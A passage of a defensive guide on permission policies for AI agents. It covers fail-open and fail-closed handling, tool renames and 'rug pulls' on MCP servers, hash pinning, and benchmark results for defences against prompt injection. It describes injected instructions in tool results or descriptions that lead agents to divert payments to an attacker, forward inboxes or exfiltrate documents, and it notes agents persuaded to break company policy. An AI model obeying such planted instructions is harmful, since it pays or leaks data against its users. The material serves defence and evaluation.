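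Suppose the administrator denies billing_refund there, and a setup script later makes the folder writable by a group. The ban no longer applies, and the user's rules or the built-in ones apply instead. In yolo mode, where a built-in rule allows every tool, the agent could issue refunds without asking for approval. Discarding only the allow rules would be safer, much as Claude Code does with the settings of a project the user hasn't yet trusted. An intruder could still delete a ban or add one that stops useful work, but a mistaken permission setting would no longer remove every ban.

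Claude Code also makes this distinction for file paths. According to Anthropic, if a path in a rule can't be used as a pattern, a deny or ask rule still applies to that exact path, while an allow rule approves nothing. Claude Code handles some other malformed rules less safely. For example, it ignores a deny rule written as Bash(command:rm *) and prints a warning at startup. The dialog that lists skipped MCP rules opens only in interactive sessions, so a deny rule skipped during the nightly reminder run could go unnoticed until somebody runs the command that checks the installation.

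A misspelled setting can remove a restriction too. Agent Assembly's *Policy YAML Reference* documents a gateway that accepts policy files with unknown settings, prints a warning and ignores those settings when it runs. This entry misspells requires_approval_if:

```yaml
tools:
  billing_refund:
    requires_aproval_if: "args.amount > 50"
```

A listed tool is allowed unless the file restricts it, so the agent could make refunds of any size without approval. Agent Assembly tells users to treat such warnings as bugs. This is good advice, but users wouldn't need it if the gateway rejected the file.

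Ankatech's *Rotation Policy Unresolvable* argues for rejecting a whole policy over one bad entry. It concerns software that manages cryptographic keys, where silently dropping an entry would weaken the operator's policy. Inspect also raises an error for a pattern it doesn't support. Such an error does little harm when it keeps a test from starting, but a single typo could stop every agent in a company.

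The company could avoid this by validating a new file before it takes effect and keeping the old one if the new one is invalid. However, if the new file was meant to ban something, the old file still allows it. *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), an IETF draft still in progress, addresses a related problem in which a control service may send out a stricter policy, but some of the programs meant to enforce it never apply it. Whoever issues an urgent ban therefore needs confirmation from each harness that it is using the new rules.

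### Conditions that the harness can't compute

Part of the check may fail on a particular call even when the file is valid and the service is working. According to UK AISI, if the code that formats a tool's calls for an approver crashes, Inspect rejects the call and sends the model the reason. If Inspect showed the raw arguments instead, the approver might miss what the formatting was meant to make clear.

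If an approver chooses "modify" but supplies no modified call, Inspect treats the answer as a rejection. It also raises an error if a policy is active and the model's provider would run an MCP server's tools itself, because Inspect couldn't check those calls.

In Agent Assembly's gateway, the condition after `requires_approval_if` determines whether a call needs a person's approval. If the gateway can't evaluate the condition, it requires approval. But if the condition refers to an argument that the call doesn't contain, the gateway treats that part of the condition as false.

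With the misspelling corrected, the company's condition is args.amount > 50. If the billing company renames the argument from "amount" to "total", a $4,000 refund will have no "amount", so the condition will be false and the refund will run without approval or an error message. The company can't add a clause to catch the missing argument, since any clause about it would be false too. The company would have to require approval for every refund until someone updates the rule.

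Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for the Agent Governance Toolkit, also treats a condition as false when its field is missing. It is less clear about outside policy engines, which the toolkit consults when none of its own rules match. Under one section, the default action applies if all of them return errors, and the default is "allow" unless the policy's author changes it. A later section requires a denial when communication with them fails. The sections are consistent if the first covers errors that an engine reports and the second covers errors that nothing catches. But then the connecting code would determine whether an outage led to "allow" or "deny".

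### Preconditions and prohibitions

Whether a missing fact lets a call through often depends on the rule's phrasing. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a company's written policy into rules for a program that checks tool calls. A prohibition blocks a tool while a condition holds, and a precondition blocks it until a condition holds.

Suppose the small company refunds only paid invoices. It can write this rule as a prohibition, which blocks billing_refund while the record shows that the invoice is unpaid, or as a precondition, which blocks billing_refund until the record shows that the invoice is paid.

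| What the record shows | Prohibition | Precondition |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice is paid | allow | allow |
| The invoice is unpaid | block | block |
| Nothing about payment | allow | block |

The prohibition allows the refund unless "unpaid" is among the recorded facts, and the precondition allows it only if "paid" is among them. The two tests agree when exactly one of these facts is recorded. They disagree when neither is recorded, perhaps because the agent never looked up the invoice or the billing server was down.

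For this reason, the NOMOS compiler prefers preconditions for policy clauses about confirmation and authorisation. It still produces some prohibitions. In an airline example, it turns "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks changes when the cabin is basic economy. If the record omits the cabin, the change would presumably go through.

The record contains only results from real tools and what the user has said. A hidden instruction could lead the agent to state that an invoice is paid, but the statement wouldn't enter the record. When the checking program blocks a call, it sends the agent the rule and the policy sentence it is based on. If a refund was blocked because a fact was missing from the record, the office agent could then look up the invoice and propose the refund again.

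A badly written precondition can block a tool forever. In one of the compilations by Yu and colleagues, the language model that drafts the rules turned an instruction to authenticate the user first into a precondition on every tool, including the two that perform authentication. The company would make the same mistake if its rule about paid invoices also applied to billing_get_invoice, because the agent could never find out that an invoice was paid. The compiler removes from each rule the tools needed to satisfy it. But it checks one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other.

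Repairing a faulty check so that it refuses more calls can also make the agent fail at harmless tasks. Some compiled prohibitions checked an argument that their tool didn't have, so they never blocked anything. On one test suite, replacing such a rule with a broader one stopped the attacks that had been getting through but cut success on harmless tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%.

The company can apply this distinction to its refund script in Claude Code. If an allow rule covers billing_refund and the script denies refunds above $50, those refunds go through when the script crashes, because the allow rule still applies. If there is no allow rule and the script approves refunds of up to $50, what happens after a crash depends on the permission mode. Claude Code prompts the user in the default mode and refuses the refund in dontAsk. In bypassPermissions mode, the refund runs under either version.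 The second version is safer and takes no more work to write.

### Failures in Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* (ACS), in public preview, is the policy layer for version 5.0 of the Agent Governance Toolkit. ACS stores nothing between calls, so the application sends it a complete description of the current situation each time. ACS evaluates the policy and returns one of five verdicts: allow, warn, deny, escalate or transform. "Transform" lets the call proceed with changes, such as a redacted message.

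If something fails during the check, ACS returns "deny" and applies no changes. According to Microsoft, this applies to failures in the policy, in the evidence that classifiers and other services supply, and in the processing of the verdict. "Escalate" sends the call to an approval system, and if there isn't one, the application has to refuse the call.

Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* reserves the reason prefix "runtime_error:" for these failures and doesn't allow policies to use it. An administrator can therefore tell from the log whether a rule forbade a call or the check failed.

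Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* shows both kinds of default in one program. Its policy for an email tool allows everything except messages to addresses at example.net, so a message that no rule mentions goes out. The reader then changes the configuration so that ACS looks for the tool's name in a place that doesn't exist, and ACS denies the call.

ACS can't detect every missing fact this way, because a policy may return a decision even when a fact is missing. The tutorial's policy is written in Rego, a language in which a condition on a missing field isn't met. If the email tool's next version renamed the "to" field to "recipient", the ban on example.net would stop working. The policy would return its default, "allow", and ACS would have no error to report.

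A rule that Microsoft published for customer records withholds records in three sensitive tiers. It explicitly treats a record without a tier as "standard", so the agent receives it. A fallback of "restricted" would withhold that record, but it would also withhold ordinary records that nobody had labelled.

As with any check outside the tools, ACS protects nothing if the application doesn't send it the call or ignores the verdict.

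### When stopping is dangerous

Refusing every call during a failure is easy to justify for the office agent, because a refund or a payment reminder can wait until morning. Refusal may do more harm when an agent repairs computer systems. Suppose the agent has taken traffic off a faulty server and is about to restart the server when the policy service goes down. If the harness refuses the restart, customers are left with less capacity than they need. The outage the agent is repairing may also have taken down the policy service, in which case the harness is blocking the repair that would restore it.

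Anthropic exempts Stop hooks from the onFailure setting. A Stop hook runs when Claude is about to finish, and blocking at that point sends Claude back to work. Claude can't repair a hook that won't run, so if a failed Stop hook blocked, Claude might keep working indefinitely.

The main objection to failing open is that an attacker may be able to cause the failure. NHIMG, an industry site about the identities of software agents, says that failing open turns a temporary outage into an authorisation bypass. Anyone who overloaded the policy service would also switch off its bans, and a repair agent is likely to hold powerful credentials.

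The harness can also treat calls differently depending on their risk. NHIMG notes that a system can stay available while refusing high-risk actions. AegisAgent allows only low-risk reads during some failures. Under that rule, the repair agent could keep examining the fault and report which steps it had completed, so that a person with separate access could finish the repair.

Another option is to reuse earlier decisions while the service is down. NHIMG reports that vendors disagree about whether this counts as failing closed. Reuse seems defensible for an identical call made a few minutes later, but permission to restart one server shouldn't cover another. It also can't help with a step the agent hasn't proposed before.

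For planned repairs, the company can have the policy service approve the whole sequence, including the steps to undo it, before the agent changes anything. The harness would store the approved steps locally, with exact arguments and an expiry time. If the service then failed, the agent could still restart that server or restore its traffic, and the harness would refuse everything else. This avoids most of the danger of stopping halfway without giving an attacker a general way around the policy, but a person would still need to handle any unexpected fault during the repair.

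## Keeping the rules complete as tools change

A tool-use policy can become incomplete without anybody editing it, because other people control some of the tools. The small company may have a sound rule for each of its office agent's five tools today, and any of these changes could still leave a gap:

| Change | Example | What decides the call afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A server adds a tool | the supplier adds billing_export_all | the default decision |
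| A harness update adds a tool | the new version includes a browser | the default decision |
| A tool gets a new name | billing_refund becomes billing_issue_refund | the default decision, because the old rule matches nothing |
| A tool changes but keeps its name | billing_get_invoice gains an option to return every customer's invoices | the old rule |

If the default is to refuse, new tools stay blocked unless a broad pattern already allows them. A renamed tool stops working, which somebody will probably notice. If the default is to allow, renaming a tool such as billing_refund ends any ban written for that name, and nobody gets an error.

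A default for tools that no rule covers doesn't help when a tool changes but keeps its name. The company's allow rule for billing_get_invoice still matches after the change, so the agent can fetch every customer's invoices with a permission meant for looking up one invoice.

### How often tools change

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes a real case from Desktop Commander, an MCP server with a tool for running commands. In version 0.1.34, the tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added an argument that chooses which shell runs the command. After that change, a rule that checked the command's text with one shell in mind no longer determined what could run. Every old call still worked, so an ordinary compatibility test would have passed.

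Such changes are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the published versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%.

The official MCP registry doesn't help an administrator follow these changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the registry's 72,606 version records and found that none contained tool definitions, because the registry's format has no field for them. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 370 had moved their remote service to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but an installed client isn't notified of a move and can't distinguish a migration from a takeover.

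A connected client can at least learn that a server's tool list has changed. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a server can specify how long its list stays valid, for example five minutes, and can send a notification that makes the client fetch the list again sooner. But when Ameur and colleagues examined eight products, including client software, developer kits and a scanner, none of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked for approval again after an approved tool started accepting more inputs. VS Code, for instance, derives a tool's identifier from its name, so earlier approvals still apply after the change.

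A malicious supplier can exploit this by changing the tool after approval, an attack that security researchers call a rug pull. *ETDI* (2025) describes a wallpaper tool that keeps its name and version label but starts uploading financial documents.

### Comparing the tools with the rules

To find gaps before the agent does, an administrator can compare the tools it can reach with the rules that cover them:

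1. Start the agent with its usual settings and credentials, connect every server, and get the list of tools before the harness removes any denied ones.
2. Run each name through the framework's own matching code and record which rule covers it.
3. List the tools that no rule covers.
4. List any new tools that only a wildcard or a server-wide rule covers.
5. List the rules that match no tool.

New tools that match a wildcard are easy to overlook. If the company has a rule for billing_*, a simple comparison will report billing_export_all as covered, although nobody has reviewed it. Rules that match no tool also need attention. If a deny rule matches nothing, someone may have renamed the tool it was meant to block. An allow rule that matches nothing does no harm at first, but it would allow a tool added later under the same name.

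The list should come from the running agent, because documentation goes out of date too. APort's page, for example, describes the read and write tools as both unmapped and newly mapped. The map is in the plugin's code, so presumably somebody changed the code and updated only part of the page. An administrator who reads only the outdated part might leave the list of blocked files empty, believing that no check would use it. Another who reads only the newer part might rely on that list while running an older version of the plugin that doesn't check it. Creating a dummy file that matches a blocked pattern and asking the agent to read it would show within a minute whether the plugin checks the list.

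Some software automates part of the comparison. The MCP client in Zeph (2026), an open-source agent, compares the tools a server advertises with the operator's list of expected tools. It warns about unexpected tools or filters them out, depending on the server's trust level.

By default, according to AWS, Amazon's gateway keeps its own catalogue of each server's tools and refreshes it when somebody changes the connection or requests a synchronisation. The company could therefore review the supplier's new list before synchronising. It could also give the connection a fixed tool schema. AWS's *SynchronizeGatewayTargets* states that this prevents synchronisation until somebody removes the schema. A fixed schema freezes the definitions that the gateway uses, but the supplier can still change the program behind them.

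### Pinning tool definitions

If billing_get_invoice gains an option but keeps its name, comparing names won't reveal the change. The company can detect it by pinning each tool's definition with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. Changing any character of the text changes the hash. When the administrator approves a tool, a program puts its definition into a standard form, so that the order of the fields doesn't matter, and stores the hash. The program recomputes the hashes each time the harness fetches the list of tools. If one differs, somebody reviews the change before the agent uses the tool.

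Whoever sets up fingerprinting has to decide which parts of the tool definition to include. FastMCP's *tool fingerprinting*, a guide from a toolkit for building MCP servers, leaves the choice to each application. According to its code on Socket, Vercel's AI SDK, a library for building AI applications, hashes the description, input schema and title. It then reports which tools are new, missing or changed and leaves the response to the application. The security scanner mcp-scan used to hash only the description, so it gave no warning when Ameur and colleagues widened a tool's schema. Its developers have since removed the feature.

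Pinning everything creates a lot of reviews. Ameur and colleagues compared 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published over 21 months, and counted how often different rules would ask for a tool to be approved again:

| When the rule asks again | Requests for existing tools |
|---|---|
| Any part of the definition changes | 2,004 |
| The input schema changes | 1,197 |
| The new schema may accept something the old one didn't | 645 |
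| Calls that used to be valid might now fail | 617 |

Another 907 tools were new, and every rule would ask about those as well.

The last rule in the table has the fewest requests, but it is a poor choice because it would have silently accepted 412 changes that let a tool take new arguments or values. At least 76 changes added or widened an argument that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how something runs. SchemaCaps, designed by Ameur and colleagues, is the rule that triggers a request when the schema may accept more. It catches all 412 changes with 28 more requests than the last rule, because it silently allows changes that only narrow what the tool accepts.

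However, SchemaCaps leads to fewer requests in large part because it ignores descriptions. Changes to a description or title alone caused 807 of the 2,004 requests under full pinning. Most were probably harmless edits, but the model reads descriptions, and a supplier can hide instructions in them. Full pinning seems manageable for a company with one billing supplier, since the average was about 51 requests per server over the 21 months, although third-party servers had far more than the official reference servers. A company with dozens of servers might pin whole definitions only for those that handle money or customer data, and use the narrower SchemaCaps check for the rest.

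Reviewing changes in groups would also help. One server in the study added the same two arguments to 37 tools, and a reviewer who understands the change doesn't need 37 separate prompts.

A hash of a tool's definition cannot detect a change in the program behind it. For example, if billing_get_invoice accepts any text as an invoice number, the supplier could make it return every invoice when the number is "all", without altering the definition. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a system that compares what tools return. When somebody approves a tool, the system records the tool's responses to a set of valid test calls. Later it repeats a secret random selection of those calls and compares the responses, ignoring details such as timestamps that always differ.

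Chen and colleagues repeated such calls to 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave different responses, although the researchers had fixed the servers' versions. Fixing a package's version therefore doesn't guarantee that a tool's behaviour stays constant, though a different response isn't necessarily harmful.

Test calls find only the changes they trigger. In one experiment, two of the ten replaced tools gave the recorded response to every test call and so always passed. A tool that returned the right invoice but also sent a copy elsewhere would pass too. Repeating calls to billing_get_invoice is safe if the supplier provides a test invoice, but repeated calls to billing_refund would pay out money unless they ran in a test account.

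### Testing the rules

Administrators also change the rules, and a correction for one tool can break the rule for another. The example commands in a Codex rule, listed under match and not_match, help catch these mistakes. OpenAI compares them to unit tests, the small checks programmers write for individual functions. If an edit stops the rule for "gh pr view" from matching its examples, the author finds out when Codex loads the file.

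A not_match example can record either a command that the rule should not match or a gap that the rule's author knows about. OpenAI's example is the variant with "--repo" in the middle. A colleague who sees it in the file can write a second rule to cover it.

The examples test one rule at a time, but a decision may depend on several. To test rules together, an author can run `codex execpolicy check` with one or more rule files and the command to be tested. It reports the matching rules and the strictest decision among them. A short script could run this check on every command the agent used last month, once with the old rules and once with the new ones, and list the commands whose decision changed. Changes from "forbidden" or "prompt" to "allow" deserve the closest review, because no user will complain about them.

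Replaying recorded calls tests the rules on real work, which invented examples may not resemble. But last month's log contains no calls to a tool added today. It also doesn't show what the agent would have done if the new rules had refused one of its commands. The agent might have tried a different command that isn't in the log.

Claude Code provides another test by warning at startup about deny and ask rules that match no known tool. Anthropic exempts names with underscores, names with wildcards, and the names of tools it has removed from Claude Code. The underscore exemption matters most here because it covers all MCP tools, which outside suppliers can rename at any time. If the billing company renames billing_refund, a Claude Code user who had denied it gets no warning that the deny rule no longer works. Comparing the rules with the tools would reveal the problem.

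### Trying a rule without enforcing it

A company can also test a new rule on live calls. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how to do this in Amazon's gateway. The gateway evaluates a log-only rule on every request and records the result, but only active rules affect the decision. Suppose the company wants to forbid refunds above $50:

1. It creates the rule in log-only mode.
2. It waits a few weeks while the agent works as usual.
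3. It checks a count called LogOnlyDecisionFlips, which shows how many requests the rule would have decided differently.
4. It looks at those requests and corrects the rule if it would have blocked legitimate refunds.
5. It makes the rule active.

AWS says that if the count stays at zero, enforcing the rule won't block current traffic, but a zero count doesn't show that the rule works. If the rule's author thought the amounts were in cents and wrote 5000 for $50, the rule would catch only refunds above $5,000, and the count might stay at zero because the agent never makes refunds that large. A test refund of $80 should therefore appear in the count before anybody relies on the rule.

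The gateway also tests each log-only rule separately from the others. Suppose the company drafts one rule that permits billing_export_all and another that forbids it to everyone except the accountant. The test will show that the second rule changes no decisions, because the gateway already refuses every export. The second rule would change decisions only once the first was active.

The whole policy engine has a similar setting, called log-only mode. Confusing the two would be a serious mistake, because in log-only mode the engine enforces none of its rules, including bans that were already active. This mode suits a gateway whose first policy is still being tested. Neither setting is appropriate for an urgent ban, because both let the harmful calls continue.

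### Checking the configuration for drift

A machine's settings can also stop matching what an administrator approved, because users add servers, save approvals and turn on features while they work. With OpenClaw, an administrator can write the requirements in a separate file, and a command compares them with the current settings. According to OpenClaw's *Policy*, the check reports differences but doesn't block tool calls.

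For example, the requirements file can list the MCP servers that agents may use and require each governed tool to have a stated risk level, data sensitivity and owner. It can also list the saved command approvals that somebody has reviewed. If a user has since clicked "always" for another command, the check reports the mismatch. Few other products offer a way to find these accumulated approvals. If the file of saved approvals is missing, OpenClaw reports that it couldn't check the requirement instead of counting it as met. It also reports unknown settings in the requirements file as errors.

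The list of permitted servers wouldn't reveal billing_export_all, because the billing server is already approved. A drift check therefore can't replace comparing tools with rules, and both are useful only if somebody runs them regularly and reads the results.

### A complete policy for the office agent

The small company's policy fits in about ten lines. This version uses the format of Inspect, which rejects any call that no entry matches:

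```yaml
approvers:
  # Run without asking
  - name: auto
    tools: ["files_rea[d]", "billing_get_invoic[e]"]
  # Approve one refund of up to $50 per session; pass on the rest
  - name: company/refund_limit
    tools: "billing_refun[d]"
  # Ask a person
  - name: human
    tools: ["billing_refund", "mail_send"]
  # shell is left out on purpose, so every call to it fails
```

The company has to write the refund_limit function itself. The square brackets stop Inspect from treating the names as prefixes. Without the last comment, the next administrator couldn't tell that shell was left out on purpose.

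Alongside the policy, the company keeps a hash of each tool's definition and a few example calls with the decisions it expects. Every night a script compares the tools and hashes with the approved ones and emails any difference to the administrator. When the supplier adds billing_export_all, events could go like this:

1. The harness fetches the supplier's new list, and the model sees the export tool among its tools.
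2. An employee asks what customers owe in total, and the agent calls billing_export_all.
3. Inspect finds no entry that matches the name and rejects the call.
4. That night, the script reports one tool that no entry covers.
5. The administrator reads the definition, tries the tool in a test account and adds "billing_export_all" to the entry for a person, since staff occasionally need totals.
6. The administrator stores the new tool's hash, adds an example call that should go to a person, and replays last month's calls. None of the old decisions should change.

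If the supplier had instead added the export as an option on billing_get_invoice, the "auto" entry would have approved the call, whether an employee or a hidden instruction had prompted it. The script would have reported the changed hash that night, possibly hours after the data had left. To prevent this, the company would have to compare hashes whenever the harness fetches the tool list, and withhold any changed tool until someone reviews it.

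## What tool rules prevent in tests, and what they miss

The small company can't tell from reading its ten-line policy how many attacks the policy would stop. Researchers have tested comparable rules on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with simulated tools and automatic scoring. To test defences against attacks, they mostly use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 tasks in online banking, team chat in Slack, travel booking, and office work with email and files. They pair these tasks with attackers' goals, usually for a total of 949 attacked runs, and hide the attacker's instructions in text that the tools return.

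The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. The completion rate is the share of the user's tasks that the agent finishes. Both rates are needed to judge a harness, because one that refused every call would stop every attack but finish no tasks.

### Choosing the tools for each task

In tool filtering, one of AgentDojo's original defences, a model reads the user's request before the agent starts and lists the tools the task needs. The harness removes the rest. If an employee asks the office agent what a customer owes, the filter might keep only files_read and billing_get_invoice. A hidden instruction to email the invoices to a stranger then fails, because the agent has no mail_send tool.

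In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) ran the filter five times on all 97 tasks and 949 attacks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent. The filter adds only one model request per task, and it cut attack success from 25.2% to 4.2%. Task completion fell from 79.0% to 72.4% without an attack but rose from 56.9% to 63.5% under attack, presumably because fewer injected instructions pulled the agent away from its task.

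The filter has to choose tools before the agent has read anything, which is a problem when the request doesn't reveal what the task involves. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. The email asks for a summary on Slack, but a filter that saw only the request had no reason to keep the Slack tools. *Progent* also points out that the filter ignores arguments, so once it keeps a tool, the agent can use that tool for anything.

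Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, got a much worse result for rules on tool names. They replayed recorded tool calls without a language model, after turning about a fifth of the eligible calls into misuse, such as a file path outside the project or a dangerous shell command. They did this 225 times, 45 times for each of five increasingly strict policies:

| Policy | Misuse blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Tasks completed |
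|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Check argument types | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Also allow or deny whole tools | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Also limit argument values and the number of calls | 59.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Also require approvals and redact outputs | 68.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The zero for whole-tool rules is due in large part to the design of the test. Most of the planted misuse was bad arguments to tools that the workflows needed, so a rule on the tool's name could have caught it only by blocking the workflow too. The fall in completed tasks is also hard to interpret. A task counted as completed only if it stayed within its budget and broke no policy, so a run in which the rules correctly blocked a planted call may have counted as a failure. The 6.7% of harmless calls blocked is a clearer measure of how much the stricter rules interfere with legitimate work.

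### One refund, two recipients

The refund case that Ma and colleagues use to motivate MetaPermit has the same difficulty in a single task. Alice's $1,500 refund to Bob and the $1,500 payment that Eve's planted note asks for both use send_money, and the task can't succeed without that tool. Here is what different rules would do with each payment:

| Rule | Payment to Bob | Payment to Eve |
|---|---|---|
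| Deny send_money | refused | refused |
| Allow send_money, or keep it in a tool filter | runs | runs |
| Allow payments up to $2,000 | runs | runs |
| Allow one payment per session | runs if it comes first | runs if it comes first |
| Refuse payments once the agent has read untrusted text | refused | refused |
| Allow payments to accounts in the transaction history | runs | runs, if Eve's account is in the history |
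| Allow payments only to the account that overpaid | runs | refused |

Asking a person about every payment could separate the two, if the prompt shows the recipient and the person checks it. Among the automatic rules, only the last separates them reliably. It is also the hardest to write in advance, because the harness has to work out which transaction Alice means and look up who sent the money. The rule about the transaction history is easier to write, but Eve planted her note in her own transaction, so her account may well count as known.

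AgentDojo contains a real version of this task, in which the user wants to refund a friend who overpaid for a dinner. One injected instruction is to send one cent to an attacker's account with the friend's account number in the subject line. A limit on the amount, like the small company's $50 rule, wouldn't stop this attack, because the attacker is after the account number.

### Rules on arguments, written for each task

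Progent tries to get closer to the right recipient by having a model write rules for each task that cover arguments as well as names. In the example of Alice's email, it works like this:

1. From the user's request, the model writes a rule that allows only a search for that email.
2. After the agent has read the email, the model proposes new rules for reading recent messages and posting to Slack.
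3. An SMT solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, finds that the new rules allow calls the old ones didn't. They take effect only after approval.
4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the Slack rule to messages to that name. The solver finds that this only removes permissions, so the change takes effect at once.
5. One of the recent messages tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so the harness blocks the call.

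If the hidden instruction also fooled the model that writes the rules, that model would propose a rule allowing the agent to send email, and the proposal would need approval. An attacker therefore can't widen the agent's permissions unless a person approves the change or a setting allows it.

With GPT-4o, Shi and colleagues cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when they automatically approved every expansion as a worst case. On ASB, a benchmark with ten other agent scenarios, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and completion stayed about the same. When they assumed a careful approver who would never accept a malicious address, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, and only 6% of updates needed a decision. But real people approve many things they shouldn't. Shi and colleagues also allowed harmless reading tools by hand and left out two travel attacks that only steer the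 agent towards another hotel.

Other researchers have since tested Progent and got less impressive results. Yu and colleagues compared it with NOMOS, their compiler for company policies, on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) tested it on all 97 tasks against an attack in which the attacker hides instructions in tool descriptions instead of tool results.

| Test of Progent | Agent's model | Attack success | Completion without an attack |
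|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Yu and colleagues, banking tasks | Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| *Think Twice Before You Act*, poisoned descriptions | GPT-4o | 32.0% → 19.6% | 73.2% → 43.3% |

(The completion rates in the top row are the ones Yu and colleagues quote from the Progent paper.)

The banking result is more informative because Yu and colleagues examined the failures. Of the sixteen attacks that got through, twelve came from two tasks in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, for example "like last month", and four came from refunds. The user never names the recipient's account in these tasks, so a model that writes rules from the request has nothing to put in the recipient field, and the attacker's account number passes. As in the refund case, a language that can express rules on arguments helps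 only if somebody knows the right argument when writing the rule.

The figures in the bottom row are rough. The undefended agent's attack success on the Slack tasks ranged from 0% to 81% across comparison runs that used the same model, so differences of a few points mean little. The paper also promotes its own defence, Tool-Guard, which cut attack success from 43.3% to 2.1% while lowering completion only from 76.3% to 72.2%. Still, a weaker result for Progent is to be expected, because the model that writes its rules reads the tools' descriptions, including any poisoned ones. Tool filtering has the same exposure, and 10.3% of these attacks succeeded against it.

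### Tracing where data came from

A rule can also check a recipient by where the account number came from. On the banking tasks, NOMOS applied a written policy's rule that the agent may pay only accounts the user named or accounts in the transaction history. The rule doesn't depend on how the user phrases the request. With it, no payment to the attacker's account went through in 288 attacked runs, but task completion without an attack fell from 79.2% to 70.8%.

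It also needed only three rules to cover all nine attacker goals in AgentDojo's banking tasks. Yu and colleagues found that seven of the nine can be decided by checking whether the user named the target of the change. This is encouraging for the small company because it suggests that the work of writing rules grows with the number of risky effects rather than the number of tricks an attacker can think of.

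The rule still blocked a legitimate payment and allowed some diverted ones. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the account number appears only in that file. The harness refused the payment because it couldn't distinguish that account number from one planted by an injected instruction. In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the injected instruction diverted a payment to somebody already in the transaction history, which the policy permits.

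Palumbo and colleagues made the most careful comparison of this kind of rule with simpler ones. Their system, FORGE, records every message, tool call and result, and notes which earlier items may have influenced each later one. A rule can then use a definition such as this:

tainted(x) = x is untrusted input, or x depends on some y with tainted(y)

The definition refers to itself, so the label follows data through any number of steps. If the office agent reads a supplier's document, summarises it and drafts an email from the summary, the email is tainted. A second label can mark confidential data. The company could then block any email with both labels from going to an outsider, and still let the agent email a summary of a supplier's price list.

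Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies built on these records. The information-flow policy refuses any consequential call once untrusted text is in the agent's context, and it refuses to disclose confidential data to recipients who aren't cleared for it. The provenance policy looks at the individual call. It checks whether the user asked for that effect and whether the destination comes from an acceptable source. These are the averages over five rounds with GPT-4o, with another AgentDojo defence switched on throughout that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results:

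| Rules | Completion without an attack | Completion under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Information flow | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Provenance | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The attack success rate falls to 0.3% or less under both policies if we count only attacks in which a forbidden call ran or the attacker otherwise got a result. The remaining cases involve the wording of the agent's final answer, which neither policy checks.

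The information-flow policy loses half the tasks because a language model's output can depend on anything in its conversation. After the model reads one untrusted document, the system has to treat everything that follows as possibly influenced by it. An agent that reads its users' mail will reach that state within a call or two. Alice's refund fails under this policy as soon as the agent opens the transaction list. The provenance policy can allow the refund because it checks the recipient rather than everything else the agent has read.

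Whether provenance rules are worth adding to a tool filter depends on how often attacks occur. Compared with the filter, the provenance policy stops 22 more attacks per 1,000 attacked runs but loses about 109 more tasks per 1,000 ordinary runs. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack, then over a million tasks the company would prevent 22 more attacks and lose about 109,000 more tasks, or about 5,000 failed tasks for each attack prevented. At $5 per failed task, as in the earlier calculation, the policy would be worthwhile only if one attack caused more than about $25,000 in harm. A bank might accept that, but for an agent that looks up invoices, the filter and a prompt before refunds look like better value.

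The policies also slow the agent down. The mean time per run was 5.9 seconds with the repeated request alone, 7.7 with the provenance policy and 10.2 with the information-flow policy. The median rose by only about 6% with the provenance policy, so most of the delay probably comes from a few runs in which the agent keeps trying after a refusal. The effort of writing the rules is harder to measure, but someone has to specify for each tool which argument is the destination and which sources are acceptable. Palumbo and colleagues can translate a written policy with a language model, but they warn that the translation may omit or invent clauses.

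### Rules about what has already happened

The company's limit of one refund per session can't distinguish Bob from Eve, but it caps the damage, and business policies contain many such rules. An agent may have to verify the customer's identity before changing anything, or get a confirmation before cancelling. Researchers mostly test these rules on τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop under a long written policy. These tests include no attacker, and the agent breaks rules because it misreads them or because a customer persuades it to.

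In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025), Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues at IBM had language models turn the airline's policy into small programs, called guards, that run before each tool call. They tested the guards on the 22 of 50 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The guards raised the share of attempts handled correctly from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the number of tasks the agent got right in all ten attempts from 5 to 11. Showing the agent the policy text again before each action, instead of using guards, raised that number only to 6, which is more evidence for putting the check outside the model.

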